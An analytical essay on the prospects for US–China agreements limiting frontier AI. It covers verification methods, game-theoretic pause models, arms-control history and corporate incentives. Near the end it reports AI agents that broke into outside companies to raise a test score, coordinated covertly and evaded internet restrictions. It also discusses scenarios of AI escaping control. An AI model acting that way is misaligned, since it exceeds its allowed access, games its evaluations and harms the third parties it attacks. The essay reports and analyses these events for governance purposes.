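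- The declared work really produced the declared AI systems and outputs.
- Those systems and outputs complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large jobs.
- No large collections of chips had gone undeclared.

The proposal covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This spares small users from intrusive checks, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier system might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

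This method avoids part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. If a rule covers all large training runs, inspectors do not have to decide which ones are military. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers could have made army vehicles easy to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic cost might have been too high. A limit on all large training runs would likewise sacrifice more civilian benefits than a limit on military AI.

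### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, and the layers would back one another up.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their own work | Unsolved technical problems; existing chips may need replacing |
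| Network monitors | Devices check the data that passes between chips | Technical and security problems; some versions could be added to existing chips |
| Physical sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; could be added to existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up; effectiveness unclear |
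| Staff interviews | Inspectors question employees | Simple and already used elsewhere; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and surveillance | Already used elsewhere; effectiveness unclear |

The first three layers would reveal the most about how companies used their chips, but they need years of careful engineering that has barely begun. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably defeat them until research and infrastructure improve substantially. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would also cost $120 billion. The other three layers rely on people and could start much sooner. How well they would work depends on whether insiders were willing to talk, and talking would be a serious risk for an employee in China.

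The technical layers matter for the trade-off because they are meant to protect secrets. Both governments would examine the devices beforehand, and the devices would release only a little information, such as whether a training run had complied. The missile sensor of 1987 used the same idea. If such devices worked and both sides trusted them, AI would fit the description of the dead zone less well. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but their study is a working paper without formal peer review, and many of the technologies do not exist yet.

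An agreement signed by 2030 would probably rely on intelligence agencies, declarations and interviews to verify compliance. One signed in 2040 could use much better tools if governments fund the research in the meantime.

### An agreement with a time limit

Verification of AI may also become harder while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It takes longer than six months because the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to adopt as the gap closes.

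Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster. After two years of pause, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though the gap between the two countries' AI systems had not changed.

The leader has to discover the secret programme within this shrinking window. Gan sets the value of cooperation at C = 2.5, an open race at R = 1.0 and a successful secret breakout at T = 3.2. Monitoring produces an average of m findings a month about a secret programme. With a window of w months, the chance that monitoring misses the programme is e^(−mw). A cheat receives T if monitoring misses it and R otherwise, so compliance pays at least as well when

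e^(−mw) ≤ (C − R)/(T − R) = 1.5/2.2,

or when m × w is at least 0.383. As the window shrinks, m has to rise. But each country pays 27 × m for monitoring, and it will not pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556, and the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Will both countries pay? |
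|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. This result is sensitive to the payoffs and the monitoring cost, which are illustrative. Halving the monitoring cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the limit is 10.9 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement is possible at the baseline monitoring cost. A verified commitment to equal safety research makes cooperation more valuable and extends the limit to 25.5 months.

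The model is optimistic in two ways. It includes the money and other resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring could expose, so it omits the trade-off at the centre of Coe and Vaynman's theory. It also treats monitoring as sufficient if a country would not gain on average by cheating, which at the start of the pause requires only a 32 per cent chance of catching a secret programme in time. A government that insisted on a 90 per cent chance would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

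An agreement could also gain time by limiting the growth of computing power. Baker and colleagues suggest rules on chip production for a similar reason, though they call this costly. Without such rules, the 2.6 per cent yearly chance of ending estimated from the nuclear agreements is probably too low for a pause in AI development. The exact figure of 18.9 months deserves little weight.

### Detection and response

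Sceptics object that catching a violation does not stop it. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in a 1961 essay, "After Detection—What?", that inspection deters a government only if it expects to lose by being caught. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Russia denied it and went on to deploy the banned missile.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that cheating is detected with probability p, the response to detection works with probability q, and the cheater otherwise keeps its 30 points. Cheating is then worth 30 × (1 − p × q), so deterrence requires p × q to be at least 0.67. If the response works only half the time, p × q cannot exceed 0.5, so even perfect monitoring would not deter cheating.

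Baker and colleagues treat enforcement and verification as separate problems. They list possible responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, export controls and attacks, most of which would also hurt the country that used them. The simplest response is to resume AI development. In Gan's main example this threat is believable, because an open race is worth 1.0 to the wronged country and continuing to wait is worth only 0.6. But the danger that makes a pause attractive can also make the threat less believable. In another of Gan's scenarios, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather keep waiting than join it. No amount of monitoring then deters the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly.

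The sceptics are right that a forecast should not treat better sensors as better enforcement. Detection still has some value without a court or police force, because the other side learns when to stop restraining itself. Krasnoyarsk also shows that a government sometimes backs down, though that took six years, far longer than the response times in Gan's model.

### The direction at levels 2, 3 and 4

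A crisis or notification channel (level 2) sets no limit that needs checking and reveals little, so the difficulty of verification is no reason to lower its probability. If anything, the probability should rise slightly, because governments that cannot verify a limit may settle for a channel.

Verification can raise or lower the estimate for a pledge (level 3), depending on the subject. Governments that want an agreement but cannot verify one may sign a pledge instead, as they did with biological weapons. That makes a pledge more likely on conduct whose effects others can see, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids. A pledge to limit frontier training becomes less likely, as Vaynman's argument about hostile rivals implies. For a forecast of "level 3 or higher" on any AI subject, these effects roughly cancel, so the historical rate of 76 per cent for serious negotiations needs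 little adjustment.

The estimate for a verified limit (level 4) falls below the 18 per cent rate for past negotiations. The reduction should be largest for limits on military AI or algorithms and smaller for a limit on very large training runs, which depend on chips and buildings that inspectors can count. It should also be larger for a forecast to 2030 than for one to 2040, because the technical layers need time to develop. The test for a 2030 forecast should state in advance whether an agreement checked only by satellites and other national intelligence counts as verified, as SALT I does in the table of attempts, because such checking is the most likely kind to be available by then.

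## How the stakes change the estimate

The stakes affect how much a government could gain by cheating on an agreement and whether it wants one at all, while verification affects whether cheating can be caught. For frontier AI, one argument about the stakes raises the estimated chance of cooperation and another lowers it.

If the best AI systems may give their owner a decisive advantage, neither the country that is ahead nor the one behind has a reason to stop competing. American and Chinese leaders talk as if this were so. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in the Council on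 Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that both governments want to reduce the risks of AI but give priority to leading in it.

The opposite argument is that a powerful AI system may escape its developers' control and harm everyone, including the country that won the race. A lead would then be no protection, and both countries would gain from restraint. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, argues that the shared risks would remain even if one country won.

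Both dangers may be real. A government's actions depend on how likely it thinks the shared disaster is, compared with what it hopes to gain by winning.

### When restraint becomes stable

Suppose two equal rivals each choose whether to race or hold back, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 60 points. If only one races, it gains a decisive advantage worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 100 but loses 10 to the effort, for an average of 40. Racing by either state or both also carries a chance d of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

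The first table shows the payoffs when both governments believe that d is 10 per cent. Each cell gives the American payoff first.

| d = 10% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 0, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 0 | 36, 36 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 90 rather than 60 if China holds back, and 36 rather than 0 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race and get 36, although both would have preferred the 60 they would get if both held back.

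| d = 50% | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 60, 60 | 0, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 0 | 20, 20 |

At 50 per cent, a state whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and only 50 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, because a state that stopped alone would drop from 20 to 0. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to.

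The change comes at a 40 per cent chance of disaster, where 100 × (1 − d) equals 60. In general, the threshold is 1 − R/T, where R is the value of mutual restraint and T the value of winning alone. If winning alone were worth 300 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent. But the formula treats disaster as no worse than defeat. If a government valued disaster at −100, the threshold in the original example would fall to 20 per cent.

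Monitoring also lowers the threshold. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability p, and that the other state races too if they do. Cheating is then worth (1 − d) × (100 × (1 − p) + 40 × p), and an agreement holds if this value is no more than 60.

| Believed chance of disaster | Chance of catching a cheat needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 30% | 24% |
| 40% | 0% |

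Fear of disaster can make up for some weakness in verification. For example, two governments that both saw a 30 per cent chance of disaster could rely on monitoring that misses three out of four violations.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States was as far ahead in a decisive technology as any country has ever been. It alone had atomic bombs, although only about nine. That March the State Department published a plan for international control, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely drafted. Its premise was that inspectors could not police national atomic programmes, because plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. An international authority would therefore own the uranium mines and dangerous plants, and license safer work to individual countries.

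President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Baruch made it stricter. On 14 June he proposed swift punishment for violators, with no right for the permanent members of the Security Council to veto it. He also set out the order of steps:

1. The authority would survey the world's uranium and thorium and take control of mines and plants in stages.
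2. Once control and punishment worked, the United States would stop making bombs.
3. It would then dispose of its existing bombs, and the authority would hold full information on how to produce atomic energy.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the making and use of atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the commission would work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union would keep its veto. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants but still refused international ownership.

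In July 1946, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test.

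Neither order of steps was safe for both sides. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to outsiders while the United States kept its bombs. Gromyko's would have destroyed those bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The United States would have kept its lead even after disarming, because its scientists knew how to build a bomb. A better order might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and his spies inside the American project gave him good reason to expect a bomb within a few years.

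The failure supports the argument from decisive advantage. It hardly tests the argument from shared danger, because people in 1946 mainly feared that an enemy would use the bomb, not that its owner would lose control of it. The American lead was also far larger then than it is in AI today. McGuire puts American AI companies between six months and a year ahead of Chinese ones, and China already has competitive systems.

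### Second place

China is the follower in AI, as the Soviet Union was in 1946. *MAD problem*, an article on Chinese and American attitudes to AI talks, cites Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, as saying that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior party. In *View From Beijing* (2020), Zhao writes that effective engagement with China on nuclear arms control will probably require confidence-building measures. The Global Times article *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* is an example of the distrust he describes. It warns that arms control language could be a cover for one-sided limits that make the present technological gap permanent.

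Some American analysts distrust China's motives just as much. NIPP (2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Beijing uses agreements to gain access to foreign markets, where courts enforce the agreements, while protecting its own markets.

McGuire finds no case in which rivals of unequal strength agreed to regulate a strategically critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back a follower that still thought it could win. He therefore wants the United States to widen its lead until China concludes that it cannot catch up. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will refuse a deal that keeps it permanently second, but they want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

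Extending the earlier example shows why confidence matters so much. Suppose the United States believes it has an 85 per cent chance of winning an open race. Racing is then worth 75 points to it, after subtracting the cost of 10. If China puts its own chance at 60 per cent, racing is worth 50 to China. Together they expect 125 points from a race, but mutual restraint gives them only 120 to divide, so no division satisfies both. McGuire hopes China will become less confident. If it put its chance at 30 per cent, the total would fall to 95 and an unequal deal would become possible.

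Fear of disaster could have the same effect without a change in the lead. If both governments believed a race carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the 125 points would shrink to 112.5, and a deal could satisfy both even though both still expected to win. This assumes monitoring good enough to prevent cheating. Without such monitoring, the threshold for equal rivals is still 40 per cent.

McGuire's rule also has partial historical exceptions. In 1922, Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet than Britain and the United States, and Britain, which had the largest navy, accepted equality with the United States. But both knew they could not afford to outbuild the Americans, which is close to concluding that they would lose the race. Zhao's point is best read as a reason why China would insist on equal limits, or on something valuable in return for unequal ones. Equal limits would be hard for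 the United States to accept if they let China catch up, while a freeze would be hard for China to accept because it would preserve the American lead.

### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two superpowers closer to nuclear war than any other event. President Kennedy later estimated that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). The leaders also had trouble communicating. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

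On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a teletype link that ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. It opened at the end of August. By then they had also agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Talks on a complete ban had begun in 1958 and were stuck on inspections, which the United States wanted to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Khrushchev then said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions from outside the other's territory.

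The Cuban missile crisis probably made American and Soviet leaders more willing to accept terms that their diplomats had already worked out. People often cite the hotline and the partial test ban, both agreed in 1963, as evidence that rivals cooperate only after a crisis, and the timing and the speed of the final talks support that view. But the United States had proposed both before the crisis. It offered a partial test ban in 1959, suggested faster communication between heads of state in April 1962, and put forward a draft test ban treaty with Britain that August. There were also other pressures to agree. Public anger over radioactive fallout had been growing since 1954, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him another reason to improve relations with the West.

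The wider record does not show that agreements need a crisis. Of the thirteen attempts in the earlier table that reached at least a pledge, only the test ban came within two years of a crisis in which the parties nearly fought, though the agreements on gas in 1925 and submarines in 1930 drew on the experience of the First World War. Crises also pass without agreements. The Berlin blockade of 1948–49 produced no arms control. In the autumn of 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise alarmed Moscow. That November, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

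The test ban also required little of either side. McGuire notes that both had already run a great many tests and collected the data. Both kept testing underground and ran more tests after the treaty than before it. He classes the treaty as one made at strategic parity, but the United States then had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. A better explanation is that unequal rivals could sign because the treaty left both free to keep competing. A similar agreement on AI might ban one dangerous kind of test or use while development continued.

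A forecaster can include the possibility of a crisis explicitly. In an invented example, the chance of at least a pledge by some date is 35 per cent without a crisis and 60 per cent with one, and the chance of a crisis is 20 per cent. The overall chance of at least a pledge is then 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 40 per cent, which is only 5 points higher than if a crisis were ruled out. The kind of crisis also matters. An accident that hurts companies, as the incidents with AI agents in 2026 did, may not frighten leaders the way the Cuban missile crisis did.

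### A race that defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to build artificial superintelligence undermines itself. Artificial superintelligence means an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. People who want the United States to race assume that such a system would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. The paper accepts both assumptions and derives three dangers from them.

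The first danger is war. A system that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would threaten the survival of every other nuclear power, so a rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the system was finished. Building it in secret would be difficult because it would need huge facilities. If spies got in, the rival could keep up by stealing the work.

The second danger is loss of control. An advantage could be decisive only if AI improved so fast that nobody else could catch up, which would also leave engineers the least time to make it safe. A system able to defeat the strongest armed forces would threaten its own country if it escaped control. The third danger is that the few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens.

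Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the payoffs for the two one-sided outcomes, but their explanation makes the intended order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine (11 per cent) chance that its rival will do the same, so verification could be far from perfect and still support restraint.

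That low figure depends on how little they think winning is worth. In the earlier example, the required confidence is 67 per cent when the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that would build the system despite the danger. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. It would stop only if it thought China's chance of building had fallen below 10 per cent.

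The best objection concerns verification. Katzke and Futerman think outsiders could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, and that it would not yet have spread through the economy, so it would escape the "dead zone" where Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall. But the companies nearest the frontier train general-purpose systems and sell them to millions of customers. Nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce a superintelligence, so an agreement would also have to cover ordinary commercial development. Katzke and Futerman's argument is a good reply to people who want to race, and it shows why a government might change its mind. It is weaker as a prediction because it assumes governments already believe in the dangers.

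### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that the threat of attack could be a source of stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no state would bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that governments make these steps clear to one another and build data centres away from cities, to reduce the risk that sabotage leads to a wider war.

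Unlike a treaty, this arrangement does not require trust, and it gives the follower a way to avoid permanent second place. But it may be hard to know when to act. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Here it has to sabotage the rival's system before it is ready, on uncertain evidence about what is happening inside the rival's computers. It risks attacking a commercial data centre too early or waiting until it has already lost. Developers can also spread their work across many sites, and sabotage may only delay it. Katzke and Futerman treat the same kind of attack as a likely route to war.

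Deterrence would not count as a pledge or a verified limit even if it worked, because nobody would have signed anything. It might make a crisis channel (level 2) more likely, since a government that sabotages a rival's project needs a way to tell the rival that it is not starting a war.

### An agreement with a way out

A government may be more willing to accept limits if it knows how they will end. Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the computing power used to train an AI system. He surveyed earlier treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with states that wanted to leave early.

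Finke recommends limits for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to decide what has to be true before larger training runs are safe. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This notice is meant to let the signatories stay ahead if an outside country starts to catch up. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, addresses when limits should begin and proposes shared warning signs linked to enforceable brakes.

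An exit makes second place less permanent and lets a leader give up less, but it also weakens the agreement. Finke acknowledges that developers could use the final months to prepare for a burst of activity, and he assumes that the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a loss of reputation. In the earlier example with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone brings 30 points more than mutual restraint, so the loss of reputation would have to take at least 30 points from a cheat, which is half the value of the agreement. Finke avoids this difficulty by assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. His proposal gives governments little reason to want an agreement, though it could improve one they already want.

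### What each government would have to believe

The prospects for cooperation depend on whether both governments believe that a race could end in disaster for themselves as well as their rival. If the United States saw a 50 per cent chance of disaster and China saw 10 per cent, China would race whatever the United States did, and the United States would then race too. The less worried government therefore decides whether there is a race, unless monitoring is good enough to change its mind.

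Neither government appears close to the threshold for unverified restraint. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that China had already rejected a slowdown and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks Chinese leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Chinese companies have less computing power, so the point at which AI improves itself beyond human control seems far off to them. Chan says Beijing worries more that AI could help a mass movement overthrow the Communist Party.

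MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It collects statements by Chinese officials, including a call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". MIRI campaigns for limits on AI, and such statements are easy to make. But the statements still show that Chinese officials have an accepted way to talk about the danger, and the warning in *Qiushi* is another example.

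Given present beliefs, the stakes make the estimate for a verified limit on frontier AI even lower than the difficulty of verification alone implies. They slightly raise the estimate for a crisis channel, because misunderstandings do more harm when the technology is more dangerous, and a channel doesn't require either country to give up a lead. The estimate for a pledge on a narrow danger, such as keeping AI from helping terrorists make weapons, should change little. The estimate for a limit would rise if both governments began to make real sacrifices for safety, for example by delaying their own most capable systems even when that helped the other country.

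## How private firms change the estimate

In the United States, the company building a frontier AI system usually decides whether to delay it. But in most of the seventeen attempts at agreement counted earlier, governments owned the technology or had ordered it. Private shipyards built many of the battleships, although only navies bought them. Shipbuilders still cared about the outcome. In 1929 the lobbyist William Shearer sued three American shipbuilders, saying they owed him fees for working against an agreement at the 1927 naval conference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have far more to protect, because they sell their systems to millions of customers.

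A government can keep a promise about weapons it owns by giving orders, but to bind a company it needs a law, which the company can lobby against or challenge in court. Arms control had hardly touched private industry before the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study for Congress, lists among the rare exceptions two American missile factories open to inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty. The convention opened ordinary chemical plants to foreign inspectors and required each member state to pass laws obliging its companies to cooperate. Because the Constitution limits searches, American officials planned to get a warrant whenever a company refused entry.

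Stopping a company is easier when it depends on something scarce. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear work has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He suggests that governments let a developer gather large numbers of advanced chips only if it reports its biggest training runs, accepts audits and shares the results of safety tests. Countries could later combine these national rules into an international system. But Belfield was building on an American reporting requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025, so the United States would need a new one.

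### Chemical makers who asked for wider inspections

American chemical companies had not always supported arms control. Some made chemical weapons during the First World War, and the industry later helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare. Their position changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced large companies that military work could ruin their reputations.

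In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, it did so because the companies no longer made these weapons, preferred to shape the treaty rather than have one imposed on them, and would have looked terrible opposing it. That same year, the American delegation invited the association to advise it, according to Tucker's *Strengthening the BWC* (1998).

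In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked negotiators to inspect more plants. The draft covered factories that handled certain dual-use chemicals, and most of those factories were in Western countries. The industry wanted random inspections at any plant capable of making weapons, which would spread the burden and make cheating harder. Negotiators widened the rules, though by less than the companies had asked. The US government itself had become worried about exposing sensitive military sites.

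The companies got protection for trade secrets in return. Under "managed access", a plant can cover equipment, lock up documents and negotiate where inspectors go, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer their questions another way. Inspections at many types of plant last no more than 24 hours.

Smaller companies were less enthusiastic. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1997 hearing, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, Senator Jesse Helms objected that the association spoke for 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. The association's president, Fred Webber, answered that only about 200 sites would face both reporting and inspection, and that most of them belonged to his members. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and in a letter quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that staying out could cost American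 companies hundreds of millions of dollars in exports. The Senate approved the treaty that April, and Tucker considers the industry's support crucial.

### Drug makers and the protocol of 2001

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's trade association, said it supported the aim but wanted much weaker inspections. It opposed routine visits. Under its proposal, inspectors would come only after an accusation and a three-quarters vote of the treaty's governing council, and the inspected company would have the final say on what was secret.

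Drug companies feared losing trade secrets more than chemical companies did because their secrets were worth more. Tucker cites a microbe genetically engineered to make human insulin, whose DNA sequences alone had been valued at over $1 billion. The White House also consulted the drug industry late and then largely left it out while preparing the American proposals of January 1998. A badly handled visit by Russian inspectors to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had already made companies wary.

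The drug industry did not oppose all inspection. PhRMA supported ratifying the chemical treaty, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. Some industry scientists also thought the conflict over secrets could be solved. CSIS (2004), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how such scientists planned trial inspections to test whether monitoring could work without giving away trade or defence secrets.

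On 25 July 2001 the American envoy, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, saying it would not improve verification and would put national security and business information at risk. USINFO (2001), a US government news service, reports that he denied acting under pressure from drug companies. His denial is partly believable, since the Defense Department had wanted to protect its own biodefence work throughout the talks. But the companies also contributed to the result. The limits they sought would have made inspections less effective, which gave officials another reason to call the protocol useless.

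### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont spent the next decade arguing that regulation should wait for better evidence. But in September 1986 it called for an international agreement to limit emissions.

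*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the change largely to DuPont's commercial interests. American restrictions on spray cans had left producers with too many factories, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than ten years. DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s but cut its research on them, because they were expected to cost five to ten times as much and customers would not pay more while CFCs were available. Only regulation could create a market for the substitutes, and DuPont had the research skills to dominate it.

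The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made regulation likely, and DuPont preferred an international treaty to stricter American rules. It also wanted assurance that the treaty would give European producers no advantage. In its 1986 statement, DuPont estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if companies had the right incentives. That made it harder to claim a phase-out was impossible. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50 per cent cut in production.

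Scientific evidence mattered too. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman refused to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after an international panel found that ozone was already thinning over populated areas, the company announced a complete phase-out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. One DuPont manager testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue, however, that the company had in effect made the commercial decision in 1986. CFCs brought in $600 million a year, about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales.

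### What separated support from opposition

| | Chemical makers | Drug makers | DuPont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product restricted | Weapons they no longer made | None | A product with thin profits and a possible substitute |
| Secrets exposed | Some, with agreed protection | Very valuable ones | Few |
| Contact with negotiators | Close, from 1978 | Late and hostile | Close |
| Cost of having no agreement | Lost exports once other countries joined | Little | Probably stricter American rules |
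| Position | Supported inspections | Wanted much weaker ones | Supported limits from 1986 |

All three industries said they shared the treaty's aim, so a company's statement of support is weak evidence. The company's costs are a better guide, and they depend on what the agreement covers.

A ban on one harmful use of AI, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, resembles the chemical treaty because AI companies do not sell that service and would be embarrassed to defend it. But a verified limit on training would restrict their main product, and it could also expose a system's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who copied the weights could run the system without paying to train it. American AI companies are therefore in much the same position as the drug makers when it comes to protecting secrets.

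A substitute for larger AI systems is harder to identify than one for CFCs. If every developer stopped training larger systems, each could keep selling its existing ones and save the cost of the next. A joint limit might therefore raise profits for a while, much as a cap on CFCs promised to. But a lagging company would lose its chance to catch up, and competitors who privately agreed to hold back their products could break American antitrust law, so they would probably need the government to organise or approve the limit.

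### A break-in that started inside a company

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. They had also entered a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to raise their test score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

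The incident exposes a weakness in any promise a government makes about AI. For a week after the attack, the company that built the agents did not know what they had done. The US government could have promised in good faith that no American system would attack a foreign company, and an American developer could have broken that promise by accident.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training. He told a podcast that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It began releasing a new system, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Later that month another agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and the *Wall Street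 Journal* reported that it had shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor.

Anthropic also found that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies gave something up by pausing, so the pauses are better evidence of concern than statements are. But the pauses were short, and each company decided for itself when to start again.

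### Calls to slow down

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow development if that ever became necessary. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

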